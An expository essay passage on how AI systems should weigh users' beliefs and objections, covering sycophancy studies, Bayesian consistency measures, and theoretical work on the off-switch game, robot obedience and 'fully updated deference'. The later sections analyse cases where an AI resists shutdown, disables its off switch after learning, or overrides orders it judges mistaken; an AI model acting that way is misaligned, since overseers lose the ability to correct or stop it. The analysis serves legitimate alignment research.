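Part of the trade-off may come from how researchers test for it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The effect of a challenge on accuracy is

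(1 − a) × c − a × k

where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B was right about 66% of the time at first, so the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies and raised it by 5.7 with long ones.

Lee also trained a simple predictor to recognise, from the models' internal activity, when they were about to correct themselves. The predictor also helped predict when they would abandon a right answer if their replies were short, but not if they gave full replies. Shapira and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both asked models to reply with only a single letter, so they may have found more entanglement than a model with room to reason would show. Whenever Lee's steering made models abandon fewer right answers, it also made them correct themselves less, but most of those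 tests allowed no reasoning either. Reasoning also only lets a model recheck information it already has, so it can't reveal what a doctor saw at the bedside.

### Beliefs without reasons

Each of these tests has to define when changing an answer is good. Ma and colleagues require a supporting note, and Shapira and colleagues require a reliable source. Others, including Gupta and colleagues, also count a bare suggestion as helpful when it is correct, but the experimenters decided which suggestions would be correct, so a correct suggestion didn't reflect any knowledge the simulated user had. None of the tests includes an expert who is right more often than chance because they have noticed something they can't explain.

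A doctor who writes "I think it's a lung clot. Are you sure?" uses almost the same words as Ma and colleagues' pressure message. Training against that message rewards the model for standing firm. If the model learns to do the same in the emergency department, it will dismiss the doctor's suspicion even when the suspicion rests on something the doctor knows and the model doesn't. It could still score perfectly on both of Ma and colleagues' rates.

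A model that demands reasons before it gives weight to a user's belief will discard expert intuition almost by definition. It would treat the French family doctors' sense that something was wrong, or a nurse's worry, as pressure unless they could say what prompted it.

The demand also favours people who can produce something that sounds like a reason. Shapira and colleagues tested challenges that had the form of an argument but no content, such as "The relevant principle points to" a wrong option. On questions from the datasets used for pruning, Qwen2.5 gave in to these 72.1% of the time, compared with 38.1% when the user merely insisted. Pruning lowered the figures to 45.5% and 14.8%, so the empty arguments remained much more effective. Llama's rates before pruning were closer together, at 89.7% and 84.7%. A doctor who admits to having no explanation may therefore influence the model less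 than a doctor who makes one up.

Yang and Yeung (*Resist, Update, Reject*, 2026) trace the problem to how developers label training examples. The usual labels depend on whether a message gives reasons or only makes an assertion, not on how reliable its source is. As Yang and Yeung put more weight on updating, their model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of sources no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%. No weight they tried made the model both accept the reliable sources and reject the chance-level ones.

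### What a bare assertion is worth

Developers have a good reply, which is that a bare assertion from an unknown user is usually weak evidence. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users who ask about such a patient have examined the patient. As in the first section's invented example, they voice the suspicion in 60% of cases with a clot and 15% of cases without one. The other 95% have seen only the record and voice it 30% of the time either way. The likelihood ratio of the suspicion is then

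(0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 1.08

This raises a probability of 10% to only about 10.7%. A model that ignored the suspicion would lose almost nothing and would avoid overrating it, which can do grave harm, as in Joe Riley's case. The case for ignoring it is even stronger on questions of general knowledge, because users seldom know relevant facts that the model doesn't.

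Even a user's well-founded belief often shouldn't reverse the model's answer, just as a cold didn't reverse the prediction about Professor Glotz. A model that is 90% sure of one of two possible answers should switch only if the user who disagrees is right more than 90% of the time. Disagreement from a less reliable user should only lower the model's confidence. Yang and Yeung trained a model to follow this rule with 84% accuracy, but only by having each source state its own reliability, which users rarely do.

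The main risk of resistance training, then, is that the model stops adjusting its confidence in response to the user's beliefs. Tests that count changed answers don't record these adjustments, but the adjustments can still matter, as they did when the doctor's suspicion decided which of the 1,000 patients were worth scanning.

The reply is also much weaker where most users can see things the model can't. If 90% of the users in the example had examined the patient, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.5 and the probability of a clot 28%. If a developer trained one model for the general public and also supplied it to hospitals, the model would wrongly discount hospital users' beliefs by an amount suited to anonymous strangers.

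None of these experiments measures how much expert intuition a model loses this way, but researchers could test this with existing data, such as the records of patients with bleeding that Alur and colleagues used. They could ask a model to estimate each patient's risk with and without the doctor's decision to admit or discharge, train the model to resist users' beliefs, and ask again. If the doctor's decision improved the estimates less after the training, the difference would measure how much the model had lost.

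## How can an AI tell an informed belief from an unsupported one?

An AI can't run the tests that need outcome data in a single conversation, but it can still learn something about whether a user's belief is informed. It can work out its own answer without using the user's belief, compare its reaction to the user with how it would react to other speakers, ask questions, and look for a record of past accuracy or signs of expertise in the user's writing.

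### Answering without the user's belief

*SWAY* (2026) tests a prompt that has a model answer the question, "Ignoring the user's assumption, what would my answer be?" A model that has already read the user's belief may still be influenced by it, so it is safer to give the question to a second copy of the model with the belief removed. For the patient with chest pain, the second copy would answer 10%. The difference between the two copies' answers shows how much the belief changed the model's answer.

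Part of the gap may be unrelated to the belief. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to double-check their answers but didn't suggest an alternative. This changed 0 to 21% of correct answers and 3 to 40% of wrong ones, depending on the model. A fair comparison therefore needs a third copy that gets only a request to think again.

This check detects when a model adopts a claim it would otherwise reject, but it can't show whether the change was a mistake. The prompt in *SWAY* treats any such change as a mistake by telling the model not to let the user's premise influence its answer. That instruction is right when the doctor has read only the record, but not when the doctor has examined the patient.

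### The same belief from someone else

A developer can also keep the belief fixed and change who holds it, as Shapira and colleagues did with exam questions. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a measure that needs no correct answers. They applied it to questions that often have no correct answer, such as whether an action is moral, and to predictions of how an unfinished conversation will end.

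Their three conditions differ only in whose opinion, if any, the prompt contains. In the abstract condition, the prompt gives some evidence but no one's opinion. In the third-party condition, it adds that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur. In the user condition, "I" replaces the name.

The researchers also ask the model for the ingredients of Bayes' rule. The model states how likely an outcome X is before it sees the evidence E, how likely E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Its own figures then imply a probability for X after the evidence:

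P*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance of a lung clot before accounting for the patient's recent surgery. It also estimates that 38% of patients with a clot have had recent surgery, compared with 18% of those without. Bayes' rule then gives 0.019 ÷ 0.190, or 10%. If the model also gives 10% when someone asks it directly for the chance of a clot after surgery, its estimates are consistent.

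BASIL has two measures. The descriptive one is the change in the model's log odds between conditions, which shows how far an opinion moved the answer. The normative one compares the model's root mean square error with and without the opinion, which shows whether the opinion moved the model's answers closer to P* or further away. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between the stated probability and P*.

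The table gives the descriptive measure for three models, and for versions of the smallest one after two kinds of training described below.

| Model | Shift from adding a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B with BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B with BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

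A shift of 1.16 in the natural log of the odds multiplies the odds by 3.2, which raises a probability of 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 raises it to only 52%. The small Llama model's answers shifted heavily toward the user's opinion but not toward third parties' opinions, while GPT-4o mini's answers depended mostly on whether any opinion was present.

Atwell and colleagues treat the second column as sycophancy because only the person holding the opinion has changed. That is fair when the user is no better informed about the question than a stranger. But a doctor typing at a bedside may have examined the patient when a stranger has not, so the doctor's opinion should count for more. The comparison can also miss a model that gives far too much weight to everyone's opinion, because that model will show no difference between speakers.

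The normative results are harder to use because the models were inconsistent even without a user's opinion. When asked directly, the six models in the study's main comparison had errors between 0.20 and 0.45 in the abstract condition. Adding the user's opinion changed those errors by between −0.03 and +0.06. Some of the inconsistency may come from the questions. In one task, the evidence was the country where an action took place, so the model had to estimate how likely that country was if the action was acceptable, a question few people could answer sensibly.

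Atwell and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the model's first estimate was above or below P*. If the estimate was too high and the user's opinion pushed it higher, the error necessarily grew. If the estimate was too low, the upward push usually reduced the error. The researchers call this a compensatory distortion because the model gets closer to P* for a bad reason.

### Training a model to agree with itself

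The two training methods reward consistency. For each of the three tasks, BayesSFT takes the 200 cases where the model's answer in the abstract condition was closest to P*. It then trains the model to give those answers in all three conditions. BayesDPO shows the model pairs of candidate answers and marks the answer closer to P* in each pair as better.

Both methods significantly reduced the model's Bayesian error. The total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.78 with BayesSFT and to 0.70 with BayesDPO. But BayesSFT mostly replaced one problem with another, because the trained model responded far more to third parties than before. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question instead of one, BayesSFT raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34.

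The target, P*, is a bigger difficulty because it depends on the evidence E and leaves out the user's opinion. A model therefore scores perfectly by answering 10% whether or not the doctor suspects a clot. If the doctor's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 4, the right answer is 31%, but BASIL would score that answer as a shift of 1.39 in log odds and an error of 21 percentage points.

One could fix this by also treating the suspicion as evidence and asking the model how often doctors would express it about patients with and without a clot. The next table shows three models that start at 10% and give different answers.

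| Stated chance of the suspicion with a clot | Stated chance without a clot | Likelihood ratio | Consistent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

All three models follow Bayes' rule perfectly, so no consistency test can distinguish the first and third from the second. But if the true figures are 60% and 15%, the first model gives no weight to a useful warning and the third gives it too much.

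Calibration can't tell an informed belief from an unsupported one either. Atwell and colleagues corrected the models' starting probabilities against known outcomes and then adjusted the later ones in proportion, which made the models more consistent. That kind of correction could fix a wrong starting probability of 10%, but fixing a wrong 60% or 15% would require records of what doctors suspected and what their patients turned out to have.

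### Asking what the user has seen

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) divides the information behind an ideal answer into what the user has stated and what the user hasn't. The assistant has to infer the unstated part or ask for it. If the doctor hasn't said whether they examined the patient, the assistant can find out with one question: "Have you seen the patient, or are you going by the record?"

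The answer can be worth a great deal. In the example of a public chatbot where only 5% of users had examined the patient, the suspicion had a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. Suppose the chatbot asks, and four in five of the users who say they have examined the patient are telling the truth. With the same invented rates of suspicion as before, the ratio among those users is

(0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 3

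This raises the probability of a clot from 10% to 25%. If the user has read only the record, the estimate stays at 10%.

The AI can also ask, "What did you notice?" If the doctor mentions a swollen calf, the AI can weigh that fact directly. It should then give the suspicion itself less weight, since the calf may be most of the reason for it. Many experts can't say what they noticed, but they can usually answer the first question, because they know whether they were in the room.

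Common tests give models little reason to ask clarifying questions. In Basta and colleagues' main experiment, the model asked one in 16.9% of conversations, but the scripted user never answered. Ma and colleagues' test either supplies a note or withholds it, so a model gains nothing by asking for it.

Users can also give false answers, and models often miss some of them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models reliably detected fabricated statistics when they saw them alone but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Sometimes a model flagged the fabrication in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway.

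Asking for a reference can make an AI worse at judging whether a user is right. Basta and colleagues had simulated users cite a textbook without saying what was in it. The book was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, and the models had no way to look it up. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the seven models more likely to give in. It also made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though they could have done so by recognizing which books were real.

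The software around an AI can sometimes confirm a user's claims. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven models never made the change without that confirmation, whatever the user claimed, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. A hospital's login system could similarly show an AI that the user is treating this patient. The AI would then know that the doctor had seen the patient, but not what the doctor had noticed.

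### Using a track record

A track record of past predictions is the most direct evidence of how much to trust someone's belief. Few conversations include one, and many models would not use it properly if they had it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with how often later checks had confirmed each source's earlier reports. The researchers asked each model which source had the better track record and, in a separate request, which report it would accept. They then swapped the two track records and kept everything else the same.

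Eight of the models picked out the better source at least 98% of the time, but they did not all follow it when choosing a side. After the swap, GPT-6 Sol always changed sides to follow the better source, an effect of 100 percentage points. The effect was 88 points for Kimi-K2.6, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B. When nothing else separates two reports, choosing the one from the more reliable source is correct more often, so the models with small effects were failing to use helpful information they had.

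Instructions can help. Zhang and colleagues gave two other Qwen models the evidence as a structured list, then added an explicit principle for weighing it, which increased the effect of the swap by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other.

In a long conversation, an AI can judge a user's reliability by how the user's earlier predictions turned out. Suppose the AI initially thinks the user is equally likely to be someone who is right about such cases 80% of the time or someone who is right 50% of the time. If the user's first five predictions all come true, the odds that the user is the better predictor are (0.8 ÷ 0.5)⁵, or about 10 to 1. If one of the five fails, the odds are only about 2.6 to 1.

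The predictions also have to be about the same subject as the user's current claim, because a user who has been right about drug doses may be bad at spotting clots. If the AI could have checked a claim itself at the time, the user's being right shows general competence but not access to anything the AI lacks. The useful cases are those where the user disagreed with the AI and a test result later showed who was right.

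### Inferring expertise from how people write

A user's wording is always available to an AI, but it is a poor guide to whether a belief is informed. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, asked GPT-4o to rate the expertise of the person who wrote a query on a five-step scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". From the text alone, it was right 16% of the time on one set of questions and 20% on another, about what random guessing among the six options would achieve. Its answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same query. Wording is unreliable partly because anyone can copy a question full of technical terms from a website.

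Asking users questions worked much better. Cao and Huang built a system called PASSING that asks an average of about 1.2 questions before judging a user's level of knowledge. With GPT-4o and the first set of questions, it was right about 77% of simulated users and 69% of human participants. However, the researchers had given each participant a level to act out and a list of the concepts someone at that level would know. The result therefore shows that PASSING can identify a level that someone has been assigned, and real users may be harder to judge.

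Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, estimated users' expertise from how they typed as well as what they wrote. They recorded 40 students writing 1,270 queries about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise for each query on a five-point scale, and a model estimated that rating. Its average error was 0.49 points from the text alone, 0.79 from the typing alone and 0.40 from both. Experts tended to type technical terms faster and more evenly. This pattern helped with one expert's query, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling", which the text-only version had mistaken for a novice's.

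These errors are much smaller than the 1.16 of the best earlier method the researchers tested, but always answering "novice" would also beat that method, with an average error of 0.95, because about half of the queries came from self-described novices. The model also saw ten earlier queries from the same student with the student's own ratings, which it would not have for a new user. It did worse with examples from other people. Typing speed also depends on the keyboard, tiredness and any motor impairment.

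Self-reports of knowledge are doubtful evidence. In *RecQuest* (2025), participants rated their knowledge of a type of product, such as cameras or bicycles, and then judged 30 factual statements about it. Their ratings were only weakly related to their accuracy, and some self-described experts did poorly.

An AI could estimate a user's expertise perfectly and still not know whether the user has new information. A cardiologist who has read only the patient's record may have nothing to add to it, while a relative with no medical knowledge may have seen the patient's lips turn blue.

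### When changing an answer pays

An AI that can't tell which challenges are informed can at least ask whether its revisions help on average. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give an exact condition for yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of wrong answers the model reverses, and h the share of right answers it reverses. As in Lee's experiments, revising gains (1 − a) × b and loses a × h, so it raises accuracy only if

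b ÷ h > a ÷ (1 − a)

A model that is right 90% of the time becomes more accurate by reversing its answers only if it reverses wrong ones at more than nine times the rate of right ones. Suppose it reverses 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so its accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points.

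Tang and Lin audited five models on 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After the model answered, they told it that another assistant, specialised in the field, had given the opposite answer, but not why. The table shows the results, with a more recent model in the last row.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio (b ÷ h) | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy |
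|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

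Every model reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but all five in the main audit still lost accuracy. Four newer models answered a separate set of 250 questions. Three of them lost between 2.7 and 8.8 points, and only Claude Opus 4.8 avoided a loss. It made just seven reversals, four helpful and three harmful, so one or two different answers would have erased that result.

The dissenting assistant contradicted every answer the model gave, right or wrong, so its disagreement carried no information. A well-informed user objects more often when the AI is wrong, so the value of a should be the share of *disputed* answers that are correct. Suppose a user disputes 60 of the 100 wrong answers in the example and 90 of the 900 right ones. Only 60% of the disputed answers are right, so the ratio needed falls from 9 to 1.5. The same model would correct 18 wrong answers and change about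 5 right answers to wrong ones.

### Checking the evidence first

Tang and Lin also tried instructing the models to check whether the excerpt itself supported a change, and to revise only if it did. Across three of the models, on a smaller set of questions, this cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76 and slightly raised helpful ones from 39 to 45, so revising still did more harm than good. The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave an argument. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted wrong arguments 20.2% of the time instead of 24.7%, and none of the six other models tested improved significantly.

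Basta and colleagues tested a similar instruction and asked whether it made models more discerning or only more stubborn. They borrowed a measure called sensitivity from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model gives in to users who are right, and F is how often it gives in to users who are wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that gives in equally often to both groups has a d′ of 0. One that gives in to 80% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong has a d′ of about 1.7, close to the scores of the two GPT-6 models in the study. The other models that the researchers could measure reliably scored below 0.9.

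The instruction made only one of three models, Llama 3.3 70B, better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, as measured by d′. When users claimed authority, Llama had accepted 97% of wrong challenges and 99% of right ones. With the instruction, it accepted 11% and 38%. By Tang and Lin's arithmetic, if users challenged every answer, revising would make the instructed model more accurate as long as fewer than about 78% of its first answers were right. GPT-6 Luna became less likely to change its answer whether the user was right or wrong, and no better at telling the difference.

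In both studies, the model could in principle find the right answer by rechecking the information it already had. The instruction doesn't help when the answer depends on something only the user has seen.

### A user who is sure but can't say why

Suppose a doctor with twenty years in emergency medicine writes, "I've just examined him. I'm sure it's a clot, but I can't tell you why." The patient's record alone still gives a 10% chance of a clot. The checks lead to different recommendations in this case.

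| Check | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without the belief | 10% | It uses only the record |
| Compare speakers, by BASIL's standard | 10% | Nobody's opinion should move the answer |
| Ask for a reason | 10% | The doctor has none to give |
| Check the evidence first | 10% | Nothing in the record supports a change |
| Ask whether the doctor has seen the patient | 25% to 31% | The range depends on how many such claims are true |
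| Use a track record | None | The conversation contains no past predictions |
| Infer expertise from the writing | None | Style can't show what the doctor saw |

Four of the five checks give 10%, but that isn't a reason to discount the fifth. The four results match because each check leaves out the examination, which is the only thing that distinguishes this doctor from someone reading the same record at home.

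The doctor's certainty is weak evidence by itself, and the twenty years of experience matter only to the extent that they provided feedback. Emergency doctors usually see the results of the scans they order, but they may never hear about a clot they missed.

The AI doesn't need an exact likelihood ratio to give good advice. If a missed clot is five times as bad as an unnecessary scan, as assumed earlier, a scan is worthwhile once the chance of a clot exceeds one in six. Starting from 10%, any ratio above 1.8 is enough. In the chatbot example, the ratio is high enough if more than about 42% of the users who claim to have examined the patient are telling the truth. The AI should recommend the scan while still considering a clot unlikely, since even 31% is well short of even odds.

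The AI should also show how it reached its estimate. It might say that it would put the chance of the suspected condition at about 10% from the record alone, that the doctor's impression from the examination raises this to perhaps 25%, and that a scan makes sense at that level. If the doctor's suspicion actually came from the record, the doctor could then say so.

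## What can a human's objection tell an AI that knows more?

The doctor who is sure of a clot disagrees with the AI about a fact. People also object to what an AI proposes to do, and from such an objection the AI can learn about the world, what the person wants, or both. An AI may know far more medicine than the patient it advises, but the patient usually knows more about what matters to him.

### Facts and wants in one sentence

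Suppose an AI estimates a 25% chance that a patient has a blood clot in his lung, and recommends a scan. The patient has weak kidneys, and the dye used in the scan can damage them. He answers, "I don't want it, because I couldn't live on dialysis."

His sentence implies that he believes the scan could well put him on dialysis. The AI may know that risk much better than he does. The sentence also expresses how bad he thinks life on dialysis would be, and he is the better source on that.

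As before, a missed clot counts as a loss of 100 and an unnecessary scan as a loss of 20. D is how bad this patient considers dialysis on the same scale, and r is the chance that the scan leads to it. Without the scan, the average loss is 0.25 × 100, or 25. With it, the average loss is 0.75 × 20 + r × D, or 15 + rD. The scan is better only if rD is below 10.

Suppose the true risk is 5% (an invented figure). Refusing then makes sense only if D is above 200, meaning he considers dialysis more than twice as bad as a missed clot. If he believes the risk is 50%, refusing makes sense to him whenever D is above 20. So the refusal alone doesn't show whether he dreads dialysis or overestimates the risk.

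The AI can find out by telling him that the risk is 5%. If he then agrees to the scan, his objection rested mostly on the wrong figure. If he believes the figure and still refuses, D is probably above 200, and the scan was the wrong recommendation for him even though the AI was right about the medical facts.

The division of knowledge between the AI and the patient isn't strict. The patient may know something missing from his record, for example that his kidneys failed for a week after a scan abroad. He may also be wrong about what he wants, particularly if he has never met anyone who lives on dialysis.

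### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI has a reason to let a person switch it off. An AI with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The paper therefore models an AI that tries to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

The AI is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. It has three options. It can act without asking, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can propose the action and wait while the person allows it or switches the AI off. The AI knows only how probable each value of U is. The person knows U, and a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. This gives

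value of deciding alone = max(E[U], 0)

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over the possible values of U. An AI that decides alone has to choose one option for all the possibilities together, while the person can choose the better option in each. Deferring to a rational person is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the action might be good and might be bad.

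Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability p. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

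This falls to 2, the value of acting alone, when p reaches 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the same limit. Someone who errs 40% of the time objects to 60% of bad actions and 40% of good ones, so an objection is 1.5 times as likely when the action is bad. It raises the odds that the action is bad from 4:6 to even. If the person errs more often than that, an action they object to is still more likely to be good than bad, and by its own estimates the AI does better to ignore the objection.

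The limit depends on the AI's confidence and on what is at stake.

| Chance the action is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Acting alone | Deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10 | −10 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | +10 | −10 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | +10 | −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99% | +10 | −500 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 34% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, an AI that is 99% sure it is right should defer only to someone who is almost never wrong. But it should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time if the possible loss is fifty times the gain.

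Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently. In their version, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the AI's belief about U follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². They then showed that

gain from deferring = σ² × E[s] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here s is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action becomes more valuable, and a correction is any case where the person overrides what the AI would have done alone. The first term is larger when the AI is less certain and when the person's choices follow the action's value more closely. The second term is what the AI would lose if corrections came at random.

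*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool as a case where the AI shouldn't defer. The car can be nearly certain what its passenger needs, and a toddler would press a big red button for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of belief and human error, because the earlier paper's assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and a particular error model are rarely realistic.

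An AI designed to be less certain than the evidence warrants is deferential and easy to correct, but it chooses badly, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

The person in the game always knows what the action is worth, which is a strong assumption when the AI knows more facts. The patient who thought the risk was 50% would have stopped a scan that was good for him. An AI can often reduce such errors by explaining itself before it asks. In the first row of the table, if an explanation cuts the person's error rate from 45% to 20%, the value of deferring rises from 1.5, which is worse than acting alone, to 4, which is twice as good as acting alone.

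The person may also know facts that the AI lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an AI that knew exactly what someone wanted would need an off switch, because it might be missing a fact that makes its plan disastrous.

### Following orders or inferring wants

In the off-switch game, the person makes a single decision. Over many decisions, an AI can learn what someone wants and may come to recognise their mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* whether the AI should then keep following orders.

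In each round of their model, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders an inferior action, more often when the difference in value is small. An obedient robot always follows the latest order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

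Suppose someone who books hotels through an AI has picked a quiet one fifty times. If they then order a room above a nightclub, that may well be a mistake, in which case the AI would serve them better by booking somewhere else.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with the best possible estimate of what the person wants never does worse, on average, than an obedient one. The two do equally well in every round only if the person never makes a mistake. The advantage comes entirely from the rounds in which the robot disobeys. It is eventually larger with a person who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because that person's orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

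The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose the hotel guest uses a wheelchair and chooses hotels with step-free entrances, but the AI's data has no field for entrances. The guest's orders will look erratic to the AI, which may take them for mistakes and instead book hotels that the guest can't enter.

In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than the purely obedient one. So Milli and colleagues recommend that designers give the robot too many features rather than too few.

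They also found a way to detect some missing features. Suppose the AI scores hotels by price alone, and the guest orders it to book the $100 hotel when others cost $50 and $150. Someone who cares only about price might want the cheapest or the most expensive hotel, but would never rank the middle one first. So the guest's order suggests that the AI's model is missing a feature.

To use this, the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it looks for weights that would explain the order and checks whether those weights would lead it to choose the same action. If they often don't, it concludes its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when none were.

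The simulated people had simple, fixed preferences, so these effects may differ in size for real users. But any AI with an incomplete picture of a person will mistake some of that person's good reasons for errors, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. Milli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should eventually judge for themselves when to follow an order, but for now err on the side of obedience.

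### An AI that has learned all it can

*Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that defers because it is unsure what people want may stop deferring once it is sure. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, who co-authored both the off-switch and the obedience papers.

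In the first example, deferring to a person who never errs is worth 6. If the AI could work out from the person's past messages whether the action is good, it could act only in the good cases and get 6 without asking. Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth only 5, so this AI would do worse by deferring. An AI that expects to learn this much in the future also has a reason to avoid being switched off now, since it expects to do better than the person once it has learned.

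Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly concede the point. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. They accept that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Deferring to people makes sense only if their decisions are connected with what is good for them, and the same connection lets an AI learn what they want from their behaviour. An AI built so that it can't learn this way would therefore have no reason to defer. Leaving the AI with some uncertainty that no evidence could remove doesn't give it a reason either, because it will average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed objective.

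But an AI may be wrong to think it has learned everything. The AI that books hotels for the wheelchair user could become very confident after a few hundred bookings and still not know why the user keeps rejecting its choices.

In the third row of the table, the AI was 99% sure that an action was good. Acting was worth 9.8, and deferring to someone who is wrong 5% of the time was worth 9.4. Suppose the AI allows a 10% chance that its model leaves out something important, in which case the action is as likely to be bad as good. Its overall confidence falls to 94.1%. Acting is then worth 8.82 and deferring 8.91, so deferring is slightly better.

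This works only while the AI keeps doubting its own model. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI would investigate that doubt like any other question and then trust its conclusion. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its reasoning about human values reaches the wrong conclusion even after allowing for that possibility. It isn't obvious how to build in such a belief, because a system that reasons from evidence normally expects more evidence to improve its decisions.

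I̶n̶ both arguments, much depends on the difference between listening to someone and deferring to them.

An AI that asks for a person's view and then decides for itself never does worse, by its own estimates, than one that lets the person decide. In the first example, if the person errs 20% of the time, both approaches are worth 4. If the person errs 45% of the time, listening and then deciding is worth 2, while deferring is worth 1.5. The results differ only where the AI would overrule the person, which is also where an AI with a wrong model does harm. The value of information explains why an AI should listen to objections, but the case for giving people the last word rests on the chance that the AI's estimates are wrong, which it can't rule out by consulting those same estimates.

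### What OpenAI asks of its models

Language models don't calculate the value of deferring before they answer, so in practice developers decide how much an objection should count and train their models accordingly. OpenAI publishes its intentions in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

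Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, a person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value, though other evidence counts too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use past conversations, memories and other context to judge what someone intends.

OpenAI's Model Spec limits how a model may act on its inferences about what a user wants. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) warns against following instructions only literally, and equally against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the passage's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

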